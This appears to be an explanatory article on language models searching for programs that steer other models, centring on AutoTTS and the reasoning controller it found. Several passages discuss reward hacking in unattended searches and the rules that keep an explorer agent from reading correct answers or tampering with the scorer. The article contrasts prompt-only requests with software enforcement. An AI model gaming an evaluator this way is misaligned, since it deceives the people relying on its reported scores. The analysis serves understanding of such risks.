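# Language models that design algorithms and strategies for other models: what has been shown, and the risks of unattended search

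## How a language model can search for a better program

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including computer code. If another program can run and score that code, the model can search for a better program by repeatedly writing a new one with the previous score in its input. Researchers have used this kind of search to find mathematical objects, scheduling rules for data centres and faster low-level code. They have also applied it to AI systems, with one language model writing the rules that another follows.

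To start the search, people supply a program that already runs (even if badly), a way to score new programs, and a budget. In each round, a language model called the *explorer* reads the task and some earlier programs with their scores, then writes a new program, called a *candidate*. Another program, the *evaluator*, runs the candidate on a set of tasks and returns a score. The search adds the candidate and its score to a history, which the next round draws on. When the budget runs out, the search returns the best program it has.

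The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives its core in six lines of pseudocode. The system samples a parent program and a few others from a database, builds a prompt from them, has the model write an edit, applies the edit to the parent, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores. The starting program can be crude, even just functions that return constants. Some evaluators take seconds, but the system can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

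A score shows that a candidate did badly, but not why. Some searches therefore also give the explorer an *execution trace*, a step-by-step log of what the candidate did.

### What the search maximises

Written as mathematics, the search looks for the program $\pi$ with the highest expected score:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(\pi, x)\,]$$

$\Pi$ is the set of programs that the permitted edits can produce, $D$ is the range of tasks the program will be run on, and $s(\pi, x)$ is its score on one task $x$. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTTS, a system that searches for rules about when a model should stop reasoning. In AutoTTS, $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for the computation used.

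Nobody can compute $J$ exactly, because it averages over every task the program might be given. The evaluator instead uses the mean score over a finite *search set*. Because the search picks the program with the highest of many noisy means, the winner's score on the search set tends to overestimate its $J$. The usual remedy is a *held-out set* of tasks used only to test the winner.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs from four search systems and re-scored the programming-contest runs on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs' gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

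Ordinary training also maximises a score, but it does so by using calculus to make small adjustments to the weights, the many numbers inside a neural network. Program search changes the code instead, and usually leaves the weights of the model that the code governs as they were. The evaluator only has to run the candidate and return a number, without derivatives, so the method can also improve things like stopping rules and tool choices, which are hard to optimise with calculus. However, each step is an educated guess, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that most of a run's budget went on branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

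### Three rounds of a toy search

Suppose a small model answers arithmetic questions unreliably, and a program decides how many answers to draw from it and which one to return. The program is scored on a search set of 100 questions. Its score is the share of questions it gets right, minus 0.02 times the average number of answers it draws per question. All the numbers are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Share right | Draws per question | Score |
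|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Draw ten answers, return the most common | 0.68 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Draw three, return the most common | 0.58 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Draw until two answers match, return that answer | 0.61 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | The same, but give up after seven draws and return the first answer | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.55 |

Round 2 looks like a step back, and an explorer given only the scores might have dropped the idea. The execution trace shows that the first two answers matched on 90 questions, but on each of the other ten the program drew 32 answers before any two matched. Capping the draws at seven halves the average number per question and loses one right answer. On 100 fresh questions, the round 3 program might then score 0.52, slightly less than before but still better than the program it started from.

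The winning program answers fewer questions correctly than the starting program. It wins because someone set the penalty for each draw at 0.02. With a penalty of 0.01, the starting program would have scored 0.58 and the round 3 program 0.575, so the search would have returned the starting program.

### Controllers, harnesses and training methods

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. The toy program is a *controller*, a policy that controls how another model's computation proceeds. Controllers matter because of *test-time scaling*, which means improving a model's answers by using more computation when it answers, without retraining it. A controller determines where that computation goes, and until recently researchers wrote these rules by hand.

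A *harness* is the code around a model that makes the model an agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a task. It includes the prompts, tools, memory, checks and order of steps. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent system into control flow, the underlying models, their context (prompts and memory) and their tools. A harness search edits every part except the models. The agent works on tasks in an *inner loop*, which sits inside an *outer loop* where the search rewrites the agent. If the agent also runs the search, it modifies itself.

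The search can also cover methods for training a model, or research ideas more generally. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier. The explorer is given the training code and the classifier's accuracy, and proposes more layers and a different optimiser (the routine that adjusts the weights). The evaluator has to train a network to score that proposal, so weights change during each evaluation, but the search keeps only the training recipe. These evaluations are slow, so a search over training methods can test far fewer candidates than one over small controllers.

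### From architecture search to AlphaEvolve

Searching over programs is much older than language models. Genetic programming alters and recombines a population of programs at random and keeps the better ones. Superoptimisation, which dates from the 1980s, searches for faster versions of a given piece of code. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, chooses models and their settings automatically, and its branch neural architecture search looks for good network layouts. These methods were all limited because people had to specify by hand which changes were allowed, and a good set of changes for one problem was of little use for the next. A language model trained on a great deal of human code can propose sensible edits without such a list. Several groups had used language models to search for network layouts before the first famous result.

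*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that paired a frozen model (one whose weights do not change) with an evaluator. People wrote the skeleton of each program and left one short function for the model to fill in. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and the model wrote the next. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, the system ran several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, it erased the weaker half of the populations and restarted them with programs from the survivors.

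FunSearch's main demonstration was on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in an $n$-dimensional grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Each of the paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set. Results came more easily in online bin packing, a more everyday problem in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin at once. On one large test, a commonly used rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, while the rule FunSearch evolved exceeded it by 0.03%.

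AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It edits whole files of hundreds of lines in any language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines. It also uses far stronger models and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. Novikov and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that results got clearly worse when every attempt started from the same initial program, and also when the prompts left out context about the problem, so the gain does not come merely from asking a good model many times.

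Google put several of the finds to work on its own machines:

- A rule for placing jobs in data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit stranded on machines short of either memory or processor time.
- A rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications made one of the core routines in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster on average, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.
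- Edits to compiler output sped up an attention routine, a central step in such models, by 32%.

The second item is only loosely circular. Gemini models served as the explorer, but a 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train without making it better at proposing edits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that repeated optimisation does not by itself amount to recursive improvement, in which each gain raises the capacity to produce further gains. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year after the launch, lists the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips.

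The fixed loop around the model may be becoming optional. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, whole optimisation programs and let them decide what to change and when to test. With the same underlying model, the agents beat OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, on the travelling salesman problem but lost to it on a factory-scheduling problem. When the agents wrote travelling salesman solvers from scratch, the results were far worse than those of mature expert software. When they started from an existing expert solver for that problem, they improved it by no more than a simple parameter adjustment could.

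### Training the explorer during the search

In all of these systems the explorer's weights stay fixed, and it improves only because its prompts become more informative. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which runs the same loop but also updates the explorer's weights by reinforcement learning after each batch of attempts. The update makes outputs that scored well more likely.

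Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which is the wrong goal here. A search needs one excellent program, and the quality of the rest is irrelevant. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{\beta R}\,]$$

where $R$ is the score of an attempt and $\beta$ sets how heavily the best attempts count. Take two explorers, with made-up numbers. One always scores 0.6. The other scores 0.5 nine times in ten and 1.0 the tenth time, for an average of 0.55. The average favours the first. With $\beta = 10$ the formula gives 6.0 for the first and about 7.8 for the second, and the second is the one a discoverer would want.

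The method used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, cost about $500 a run, and set new records on most of the problems its inventors tried. In a contest to write a fast routine for graphics chips, its program took 1,161 microseconds on one chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry. Some other margins were tiny, such as 567,062 points against 566,997 in a past programming contest. The resulting model is specialized to a single problem, and the purpose of the run is to obtain the program it wrote.

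### Why the candidates are code

Searching over code, rather than plain-language advice or raw network weights, has the advantage that the code can be run. FunSearch discarded any program that crashed, ran too long or gave invalid output, so a confident mistake by the model wasted only one evaluation.

Code is also compact enough for people to read. One of FunSearch's mathematical objects is a list of 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. When the researchers read one evolved function, they noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, although nobody had asked for that. They restricted the next search to symmetric objects and got a better bound than the first search. Google gave similar reasons for preferring an evolved scheduling rule to a neural network trained for the job. Engineers could interpret, debug and predict the rule, and it also performed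 better.

Finally, researchers can study the search itself by comparing programs line by line. Pelleriti and colleagues labelled every edit in their 121 runs and found that the most common kind was tuning numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the explorers added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The final scores alone would not have shown these patterns. The scheduling rule is easy to read because it fits on a few lines, but an evolved codebase of several hundred lines takes time to read and understand.

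### What "unattended" means

An *unattended search* is one in which no person reviews candidates between the start and the final result. The term is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which is training on data without labels. AutoTTS, for example, runs an unattended search that checks every answer against a known correct one. The FunSearch work on symmetry was attended, because people read the code between searches and changed the next search accordingly.

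A single run may be unattended even when the project around it takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort spent finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. An unattended search also gives more opportunity for *reward hacking*, in which a candidate program raises its measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

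*Adoption*, the decision to use a discovered program outside the search, is a separate step that people can take carefully even if nobody watched the search. Before Google put its scheduling rule on every machine, it tested the rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. The rule only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already identified as able to run a job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that can't run it. For the attention routine, automated checks ran on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

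## How AutoTTS searches for a reasoning controller

AutoTTS is easier to examine than most such searches because Zheng and colleagues published the task, the instructions they gave the explorer and the winning program. In this narrow task, a model works on a competition maths problem, and a controller decides how much reasoning to use before returning an answer.

### Width and depth

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It writes in *tokens*, pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average, and each additional token takes more computation. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, it can attempt the same question many times and reason differently each time. Each attempt is a *branch*. A controller can use more tokens by opening more branches (width) or by letting each branch run longer (depth).

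Accuracy depends on how the budget is divided between the number of branches (width) and their length (depth). Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Parallel-Probe*, which came out three months before AutoTTS and has the same first author. They interrupted Qwen3 models, a family of open models from Alibaba, every 500 tokens and made each branch give its current answer. Accuracy did not rise steadily with width or with depth, and two ways of splitting the same total could give quite different results. A few branches ran much longer than the others and used a large share of the tokens. The vote across branches usually settled early. On average, the winning answer first took the lead at 31% of the length of the longest branch. Most of the reasoning after that point does not change the result, but a controller has to recognise the point without knowing which answer will win.

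### Four rules written by hand

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the simplest rule, self-consistency, which returns the most common of several answers, as the toy program in the previous section did at first. Later work uses SC@64 as a baseline. This version always opens 64 branches and runs each one to its end. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, SC@64 uses about a million tokens per problem with the smallest Qwen3 model.

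Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, made the width adjustable. Their rule, Adaptive-Consistency or ASC, draws one complete answer at a time and stops once the leading answer looks safe. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the rule computes

$$P = \frac{\int_0^{1/2} p^{v_2}(1-p)^{v_1}\,dp}{\int_0^{1} p^{v_2}(1-p)^{v_1}\,dp}$$

where $p$ is the runner-up's true share of the votes that go to these two answers. $P$ is then the probability that the leader really is the more common of the two, starting from no opinion about $p$. The rule stops when $P$ passes 0.95. Three matching answers in a row give 0.94, which is not quite enough, and a fourth gives 0.97. If one answer out of the first few disagrees, the leader needs six votes. Across 17 sets of tasks, ASC drew 3.3 times fewer answers than a fixed vote, and its average loss of accuracy was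 below 0.1%.

Early-stopping self-consistency (ESC), from *Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), is cruder. It draws answers in small batches and stops as soon as all the answers in a batch agree. On the paper's hardest maths set, with batches of eight, GPT-4 needed 42 answers on average to match the accuracy of the full 64-answer vote.

Both rules run every branch they open to its end, so neither controls depth. They also make the user wait longer. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng and colleagues found that ASC used 28% fewer tokens than SC@64 on the smallest Qwen3 model, but had to generate more than twenty times as many tokens in sequence, because each branch started only after the previous one had finished.

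Parallel-Probe, the rule they proposed instead, opens 64 branches at once and works on both dimensions. Every 500 tokens it inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening words of a final answer, and records what the model writes next. It takes no action during a warm-up of about a dozen probes. After that, it drops any branch that has disagreed with the majority at several probes in a row (they tried 8, 10 and 12), and it stops all branches once the majority answer has stayed the same for a set number of probes. On the smallest model, this saved 22% of the total tokens and 36% of the sequential ones. Without the warm-up, average accuracy on two years of the AIME fell from 25.8% to 23.5%, because the rule acted on early answers, which are often wrong.

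*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classifies rules based on a fixed confidence level as "adaptive heuristics" and reserves the term "learned controller" for a trained predictor or policy. The controller that AutoTTS produces fits neither label well, because it is fixed code with no trained components, but a search selected it for its score.

All four rules make the same few decisions about opening, extending and stopping branches, so Zheng and colleagues designed AutoTTS to search the space of possible rules instead of having researchers pick them by hand. How much such a search can gain will depend on the task. Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, compared several minimal controllers on finding a formula that fits measured data. The number of parallel attempts mattered most, and the choice of controller mattered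 less. Someone with that problem might do nearly as well by choosing a sensible number of attempts and keeping it fixed. This may not hold for maths problems, because a formula can be checked against the data during the search, while a controller for maths has only the votes to go on.

### State, actions, cost and objective

To search the space, Zheng and colleagues had to write it down. They cut every branch into *intervals* of equal length. At step $t$ the state is

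$$s_t = (q,\ m_t,\ I_t,\ \ell_t,\ \Omega_t)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $m_t$ the number of branches opened so far, and $I_t$ the set of branches still active. $\ell_t$ lists how many intervals each branch has run, and $\Omega_t$ holds the answers revealed so far, each with its branch and depth. The controller chooses among five actions:

- *Branch* opens a new branch and runs it for one interval.
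- *Continue* runs an existing branch for one more interval.
- *Probe* reveals the answer a branch would give now, without running it further.
- *Prune* shuts a branch down. Its past answers and its cost stay on record.
- *Answer* ends the work and combines the answers into one.

The cost of a state counts intervals and probes:

$$\text{Cost}(s_t) = \sum_i \ell_{t,i} + \kappa\,|\Omega_t|$$

$\ell_{t,i}$ is the number of intervals branch $i$ has run, $|\Omega_t|$ is the number of probes, and $\kappa$ is the compute for one probe, measured in intervals. Three branches that have run for 4, 4 and 2 intervals, with six probes between them, use $10 + 6\kappa$ intervals of compute. Zheng and colleagues often set $\kappa$ to zero, which leaves probes out of the total. *From Pareto to Preference* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, PersonTTS, that counts each probe as about 30 tokens.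 With a probe every 500 tokens, this adds roughly 6% to the reasoning tokens, so leaving probes out makes a controller appear to use slightly less compute than it does.

The search then looks for

$$\max_{\pi,\,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{\pi,\beta}(q)=y\} - \gamma\, C_{\pi,\beta}(q)\,\right]$$

This is the general objective $J$ from the previous section with the score filled in. $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of questions $q$ with correct answers $y$, $\pi$ is the controller's code, and $\beta$ is a setting of that code that determines how freely it uses computation. $\hat{y}_{\pi,\beta}(q)$ is the answer the controller returns, and $C_{\pi,\beta}(q)$ is the amount of computation it used. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. $\gamma$ is the weight on computation relative to accuracy. If $\gamma$ were 0.0005,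 a controller that ran 20 more intervals per question would have to gain one percentage point of accuracy to keep $J$ the same.

A single exchange rate $\gamma$ does not suit every user, since one may have a deadline and another a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped $\gamma$ in PersonTTS. The user instead sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum waiting time and a maximum cost, and a controller's score is the share of test runs that meet all three.

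The explorer's code interface is simpler than the five formal actions. One function opens a branch, runs it for an interval and returns its current answer. Another does the same for a branch that is already open, so each call both advances a branch and probes it. The controller prunes a branch by never calling it again. A third function runs a fresh branch to its end and returns only the final answer, which is all that ASC and ESC need. The controller receives the answer, the branch number and whether the branch has finished, but not the reasoning itself, so it has to decide from the pattern of votes alone.

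### Replaying stored reasoning

Scoring a controller on a live model would take a lot of time and compute, so Zheng and colleagues generated all the reasoning in advance, using the procedure from *Parallel-Probe*. They generated 128 complete branches for each problem and each model, and recorded the answer the model gave when forced to stop at each 500-token interval. When a controller opens a branch, the evaluator supplies a stored one. When the controller continues that branch, the evaluator returns the next stored answer and adds 500 tokens to the controller's token count. Because the branches are chosen at random, the evaluator repeats this process 64 times with different draws and averages the results.

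Once the table is built, scoring a candidate takes no model calls. The AIME has 30 problems a year, and 64 branches on one problem take the smallest model about a million tokens. A table for one year takes about 60 million tokens, while a live test of SC@64 with 64 repeats would use about 1.9 billion for one candidate at one setting. Zheng and colleagues report that a complete discovery run cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes, with the stored reasoning already in place before the run began.

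The 64 repeats are not fully independent. A controller that opens 64 branches uses half the stored pool each time, so two repeats share about half their branches. Averaging over the repeats removes the random variation from which branches are drawn from this pool, but not the variation from which 30 problems were chosen, and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Replay is accurate for the five actions. The models wrote every branch in full before anyone cut it up, so neither probes nor other branches influenced the reasoning in a branch. A live system would behave the same way if it probed a copy of each branch and then discarded the copy.

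Replay cannot test actions that would change what the model writes, however. A controller cannot give a stuck branch a hint, pass a useful intermediate result from one branch to another, or ask the model to check its work, because the table does not record what would have happened next. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) uses the same method to study when a model should stop looking up documents, and states that a controller can change only where it stops, not the later evidence or the model's responses. AutoTTS controllers can also choose which branches to extend, but they cannot change the text of a branch either.

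The only way around this is to record more for each new kind of action, and someone has to think of the action first. Wang and colleagues wanted controllers that could have a model revise its own solution, so they recorded up to five rounds of revision for each stored branch in advance. They also recorded six Qwen3 models of different sizes, so a controller can choose a model when it opens a branch but can't switch later. AutoTTS can therefore find better ways to allocate computation to reasoning that the model would have done anyway, but it can't find a better way to reason.

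### Five rounds with Claude Code

The explorer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read and edit files and run commands. It works in a folder that contains the evaluation script, the source code of ASC, ESC and Parallel-Probe, and results for all three. The folder also holds a history of earlier rounds, with each candidate's code, accuracy, token counts and execution traces. The explorer studies this material and writes one Python class, `OptimalController`. The evaluator runs the class on the search set, the AIME problems of 2024, at several levels of token use and adds the results to the history before the next round. After five rounds, AutoTTS selects the candidate with the highest accuracy on the search set.

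That last step does not use $\gamma$, and the instructions to the explorer do not give $\gamma$ a value. They describe the trade-off in words instead: accuracy is the primary objective, and if two controllers have similar accuracy, the explorer should prefer the one that uses less compute. The explorer has to judge what counts as similar.

A step in an execution trace might record that three branches had finished, that two of them agreed, how confident the controller was, and that it chose to stop. To show how the explorer uses such records, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem on their project page. The correct answer is 104, but the controller from the first round stops too early and returns 196, which many branches give before they have reasoned far enough. Later versions run longer and return 104.

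When Zheng and colleagues ran the search without traces, the resulting controller averaged 51.6% across three contests and four models, against 53.1% with traces, and used 43% more tokens. This compares only one controller with another, so part of the gap may be luck, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference in token use entirely to luck. The explorer writes the logging code as part of each candidate, so a trace contains whatever that code was written to record.

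The history also shapes the designs. The comments in the winning program list three earlier candidates by name and identify their shared weakness, that each could stop because of a brief spike in confidence. The program's main new idea addresses this weakness.

AutoTTS runs only five rounds, compared with the thousands of samples in an AlphaEvolve run. Five rounds work, to the extent they do, because the explorer does a good deal of reading and diagnosis in each one and can experiment between official evaluations. Its instructions encourage it to try alternative settings in a local sandbox and plot how accuracy changes with compute. More than five candidates are therefore tested on the data, but nobody outside the run can say how many.

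### One knob instead of ten

Without constraints, the explorer wrote controllers with around ten adjustable numbers, such as how many branches to open at first, how long to wait before pruning, and how much confidence to require before stopping. Ten numbers with only three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations, to be judged on 30 problems in five rounds. Zheng and colleagues report that such searches drifted to extremes, such as pruning so hard that the controller used very few tokens on the search set but was useless in general.

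AutoTTS allows only one adjustable number, $\beta$. The explorer must write a function that computes every internal setting from $\beta$, and a higher $\beta$ must never reduce the budget the controller may use. In the winning controller, the maximum number of branches is $4 + 60\beta$ and the confidence needed to stop is $0.85 + 0.12\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the controller can use up to 34 branches and stops at a confidence of 0.91. At $\beta = 1$, these rise to 64 branches and 0.97. This constraint prevents the explorer from pairing a low threshold with a long wait merely because the pair happened to suit a few problems in the search set. It also lets users choose between using less compute and reasoning more thoroughly by changing one number.

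$\beta$ and $\gamma$ are easy to confuse because both concern token use. $\gamma$ is part of the search's goal and sets how much weight each token carries, while $\beta$ is a controller setting that a user can still change after the search has ended.

There is evidence that $\beta$ helps, but it doesn't quite match Zheng and colleagues' explanation, which is that $\beta$ prevents overfitting. Without $\beta$, the search produced a controller that used 93,300 tokens per question instead of 575,500, and average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%. An overfitted controller should do well on the search set and badly elsewhere, but this one's accuracy fell by 4.5 points on the search set, AIME 2024, and by 3.2 and 4.6 points on the two contests held back for testing. These results fit better with a search that reduced token use far too much. Because the controller found with $\beta$ used about six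 times as many tokens, the comparison doesn't show which would be more accurate on equal budgets. The results do support the idea that a fixed relation between the settings kept the search away from combinations that perform badly.

The explorer still chooses the numbers inside the function, so it could fit the 0.85 and the 0.12 to the search set. The single knob leaves less room for this kind of overfitting. To reduce it further, the explorer is instructed to use simple, smooth formulas and as few constants as possible.

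### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

Zheng and colleagues advertise AutoTTS with the phrase "No human in the discovery loop", which is accurate for the five rounds. But the prompt that opens each round reflects a lot of human judgement about controllers. It is several pages long and ends with a twelve-step workflow.

Some of the explorer's instructions are advice from earlier research. Zheng and colleagues warn it that early answers are often misleading, as the warm-up experiment in *Parallel-Probe* had shown. They also point it to ready-made functions for voting and for the ASC confidence formula, both of which the winning controller uses. They ask for a design that adapts both width and depth, and say that a controller that widens cleverly but then extends all its branches equally is "not fully sufficient".

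Other passages are meant to rule out trivial solutions. The controller must be able to use up to 64 branches, the same ceiling as the hand-made rules, so that it can't look efficient just because its limit is lower. It must also be new, so small changes to thresholds and simple combinations of existing rules do not count, even if they score well. This last rule conflicts with the stated objective, because the best controller in the space might well be ASC with a better threshold. The rule still has some justification, since structural changes raised scores more often than tuning did in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied.

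Written rules can also be ambiguous. In one passage, a "conservative" controller is one that is slow to stop, which is what the explorer must produce at $\beta = 1$, but in another it is one that spends little. The comments in the winning program use the word for $\beta = 0$. Code can also fail to follow a written rule. The prompt specifies a controller that becomes more willing to open branches as $\beta$ rises. The winning program opens new ones only when the recent growth in its confidence is at or below a threshold, and that threshold falls from 0.04 at $\beta = 0$ to 0.01 at $\beta = 1$. The condition is therefore harder to meet at $\beta = 1$, contrary to the comment beside the formula. Other settings outweigh this error, and the controller still spent more at $\beta = 1$ than at $\beta = 0.5$ in every reported test, so comparing total budgets would not have exposed it.

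Then there are the rules that protect the score. The explorer must not look at the correct answers, change the evaluator or the data, or build in answers to particular problems. In AutoTTS these are sentences in the prompt. PersonTTS keeps the replay method and turns several of them into restrictions that the software imposes, as Wang and colleagues describe:

| Rule | AutoTTS | PersonTTS |
|---|---|---|
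| Do not use the correct answers | Request in the prompt | A separate evaluator holds them and never returns them |
| Do not tamper with the scoring | Request in the prompt | The explorer submits code and cannot run or score it |
| Use only the permitted actions | Request in the prompt | An automatic check bars access to files, the network and the program's own internals |
| Limit the number of trials | Five official rounds, with sandbox experiments encouraged | One candidate per round, for five rounds |

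AutoTTS enforces some constraints in code. It resets the controller file to a clean template at the start of every round, so one candidate can't leave anything in it for the next. The evaluation script passes the controller only one tuned setting, $\beta$. Candidates can't obtain reasoning that isn't in the table, because there is no model to generate more. The limit of 64 branches, however, is a constant in the class that the explorer writes, and the table would supply up to 128.

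The request not to look at the correct answers is the weakest of these. The explorer has to read the evaluation script and the code that loads the data, and the prompt encourages it to plot accuracy in its sandbox. Computing accuracy requires the correct answers, so the explorer uses a tool that reads them while being told not to look at them itself. PersonTTS avoids this conflict, but its explorer has to wait for the official score to learn whether an idea works.

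The winning program, at least, complied with the request. The published class calls only the permitted functions and contains no stored answers. Readers can confirm this because the code is a few hundred lines of commented Python.

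## The controller AutoTTS found, and how good it is

The search selected a program called the Confidence Momentum Controller (CMC). Its code does not always do what its comments describe.

### How the controller works

In each round, the CMC runs every open branch for at least one more 500-token interval. Then it checks whether to stop and, if not, whether to open more branches.

The controller counts answers as votes only from branches that have finished reasoning. It computes a confidence $c$ from those votes, using ASC's formula for the leader and the runner-up. $c$ is zero until a branch finishes. One finished branch gives 0.75, three that agree give 0.94, and three against one give 0.81.

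A few quick branches that happen to agree can push $c$ up too early, so the controller smooths it:

$$e \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,e + \alpha\,c$$

At each update, the smoothed confidence $e$ moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $c$. The controller stops and returns the leading answer once a warm-up period is over, enough branches have finished, $e$ has reached a threshold, and $e$ has not fallen by more than a small allowance over the last few rounds.

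If $e$ is below the threshold and has hardly grown over those rounds, the controller opens new branches. While $e$ is growing quickly, it opens none, because the growth suggests that running the existing branches further is already working.

After the warm-up, a branch whose latest answer matches the leader runs for two or three intervals per round instead of one. The controller abandons a branch whose answer differs for many rounds in a row, but it always keeps at least two unfinished branches running.

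All these settings follow from $\beta$:

| Setting | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Branches at the start | 5 | 8 |
| Most branches allowed | 34 | 64 |
| New branches each time it widens | 2 | 4 |
| Warm-up, in rounds | 6 | 10 |
| Smoothing weight $\alpha$ | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Smoothed confidence needed to stop | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Finished branches needed to stop | 4 | 5 |
| Rounds over which it measures the trend | 5 | 8 |
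| Largest fall in $e$ that still allows a stop | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Largest growth in $e$ that still allows widening | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Intervals per round for an agreeing branch | 2 | 3 |
| Rounds of disagreement before abandonment | 8 | 12 |

### One question at β = 0.5

Suppose a question has two popular answers, 52 and 40. The table shows how the CMC handles it, with rounds numbered from 0 as in the code. The question and branches are invented, but the confidences are what the code would compute.

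| Round | What happens | Votes, 52 to 40 | $c$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Five branches run, none finishes | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3–7 | Still none finishes, so two new branches open each round | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | The first branch finishes | 1–0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 9 | Two more finish | 3–0 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 10 | A dissenting branch finishes | 3–1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 11 | Two more finish | 5–1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
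| 12 | One more finishes, and the controller stops | 6–1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The controller returns 52. Without smoothing, it would have stopped one round earlier, in round 11, with the same threshold and the same minimum of four finished branches. At $\beta = 1$, a vote of 6–1 would not be enough even without smoothing, because it gives 0.965, which is below the threshold of 0.97.

By round 12 the controller has opened 15 branches, and eight are still running. If all eight currently answer 40, then nine of the 15 branches give 40, yet the controller returns 52. That may well be right, since these eight are at most 4,500 tokens into their reasoning and early answers are often wrong. But the votes would be the same if 40 were correct and took longer to reach, and in that case the controller would have stopped too soon.

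The controller abandoned no branches in this example. It starts counting disagreement only once there is a leader, in this case at round 9, so it could not abandon a branch before round 16.

### Where the code and its comments disagree

The longest comment in the program describes a priority queue in which each round has a limited budget of steps and the branches that have run furthest go first. The code does sort the branches this way, but it has no such budget and then runs all of them, so the sorting can't change how far any branch gets. At most it could affect which answer wins a tie.

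The widening threshold works the wrong way round, as the previous section described, but this matters little. Confidence stays at exactly zero until a branch finishes, which the comments don't mention, and zero growth counts as a stall at any $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the controller therefore adds two branches a round from round 3 onwards, and if none finishes, it has opened all 34 by the time the oldest have run for 9,500 tokens. At $\beta = 1$ it has opened all 64 by 10,000 tokens. The average branch in these experiments ran for between about 14,000 and 20,000 tokens, depending on the model and the contest. So on many of the hard problems the widening rule probably never responds to a trend in confidence, and just opens branches on a fixed timetable until it reaches the limit.

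The smoothing is weaker than it looks because the code updates $e$ twice in every round, once before running the branches and once after. With $\alpha = 0.30$, two updates move $e$ about 51% of the way to a steady $c$, where one would move it 30%. If five branches finish together and agree at $\beta = 1$, and nothing changes after that, the code stops in the seventh round, counting the one in which they finished. With one update a round, it would stop in the twelfth. The second update also saves a round in the worked example, since with only one update $e$ would have been 0.90 in round 12.

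The explorer evidently had trouble with this part of the program. In one comment, it wrote that $\alpha$ rises with $\beta$. In a later one, it noted that this would have the opposite of the intended effect, and reversed the formula. The code uses the reversed formula, but the explorer left both comments in place.

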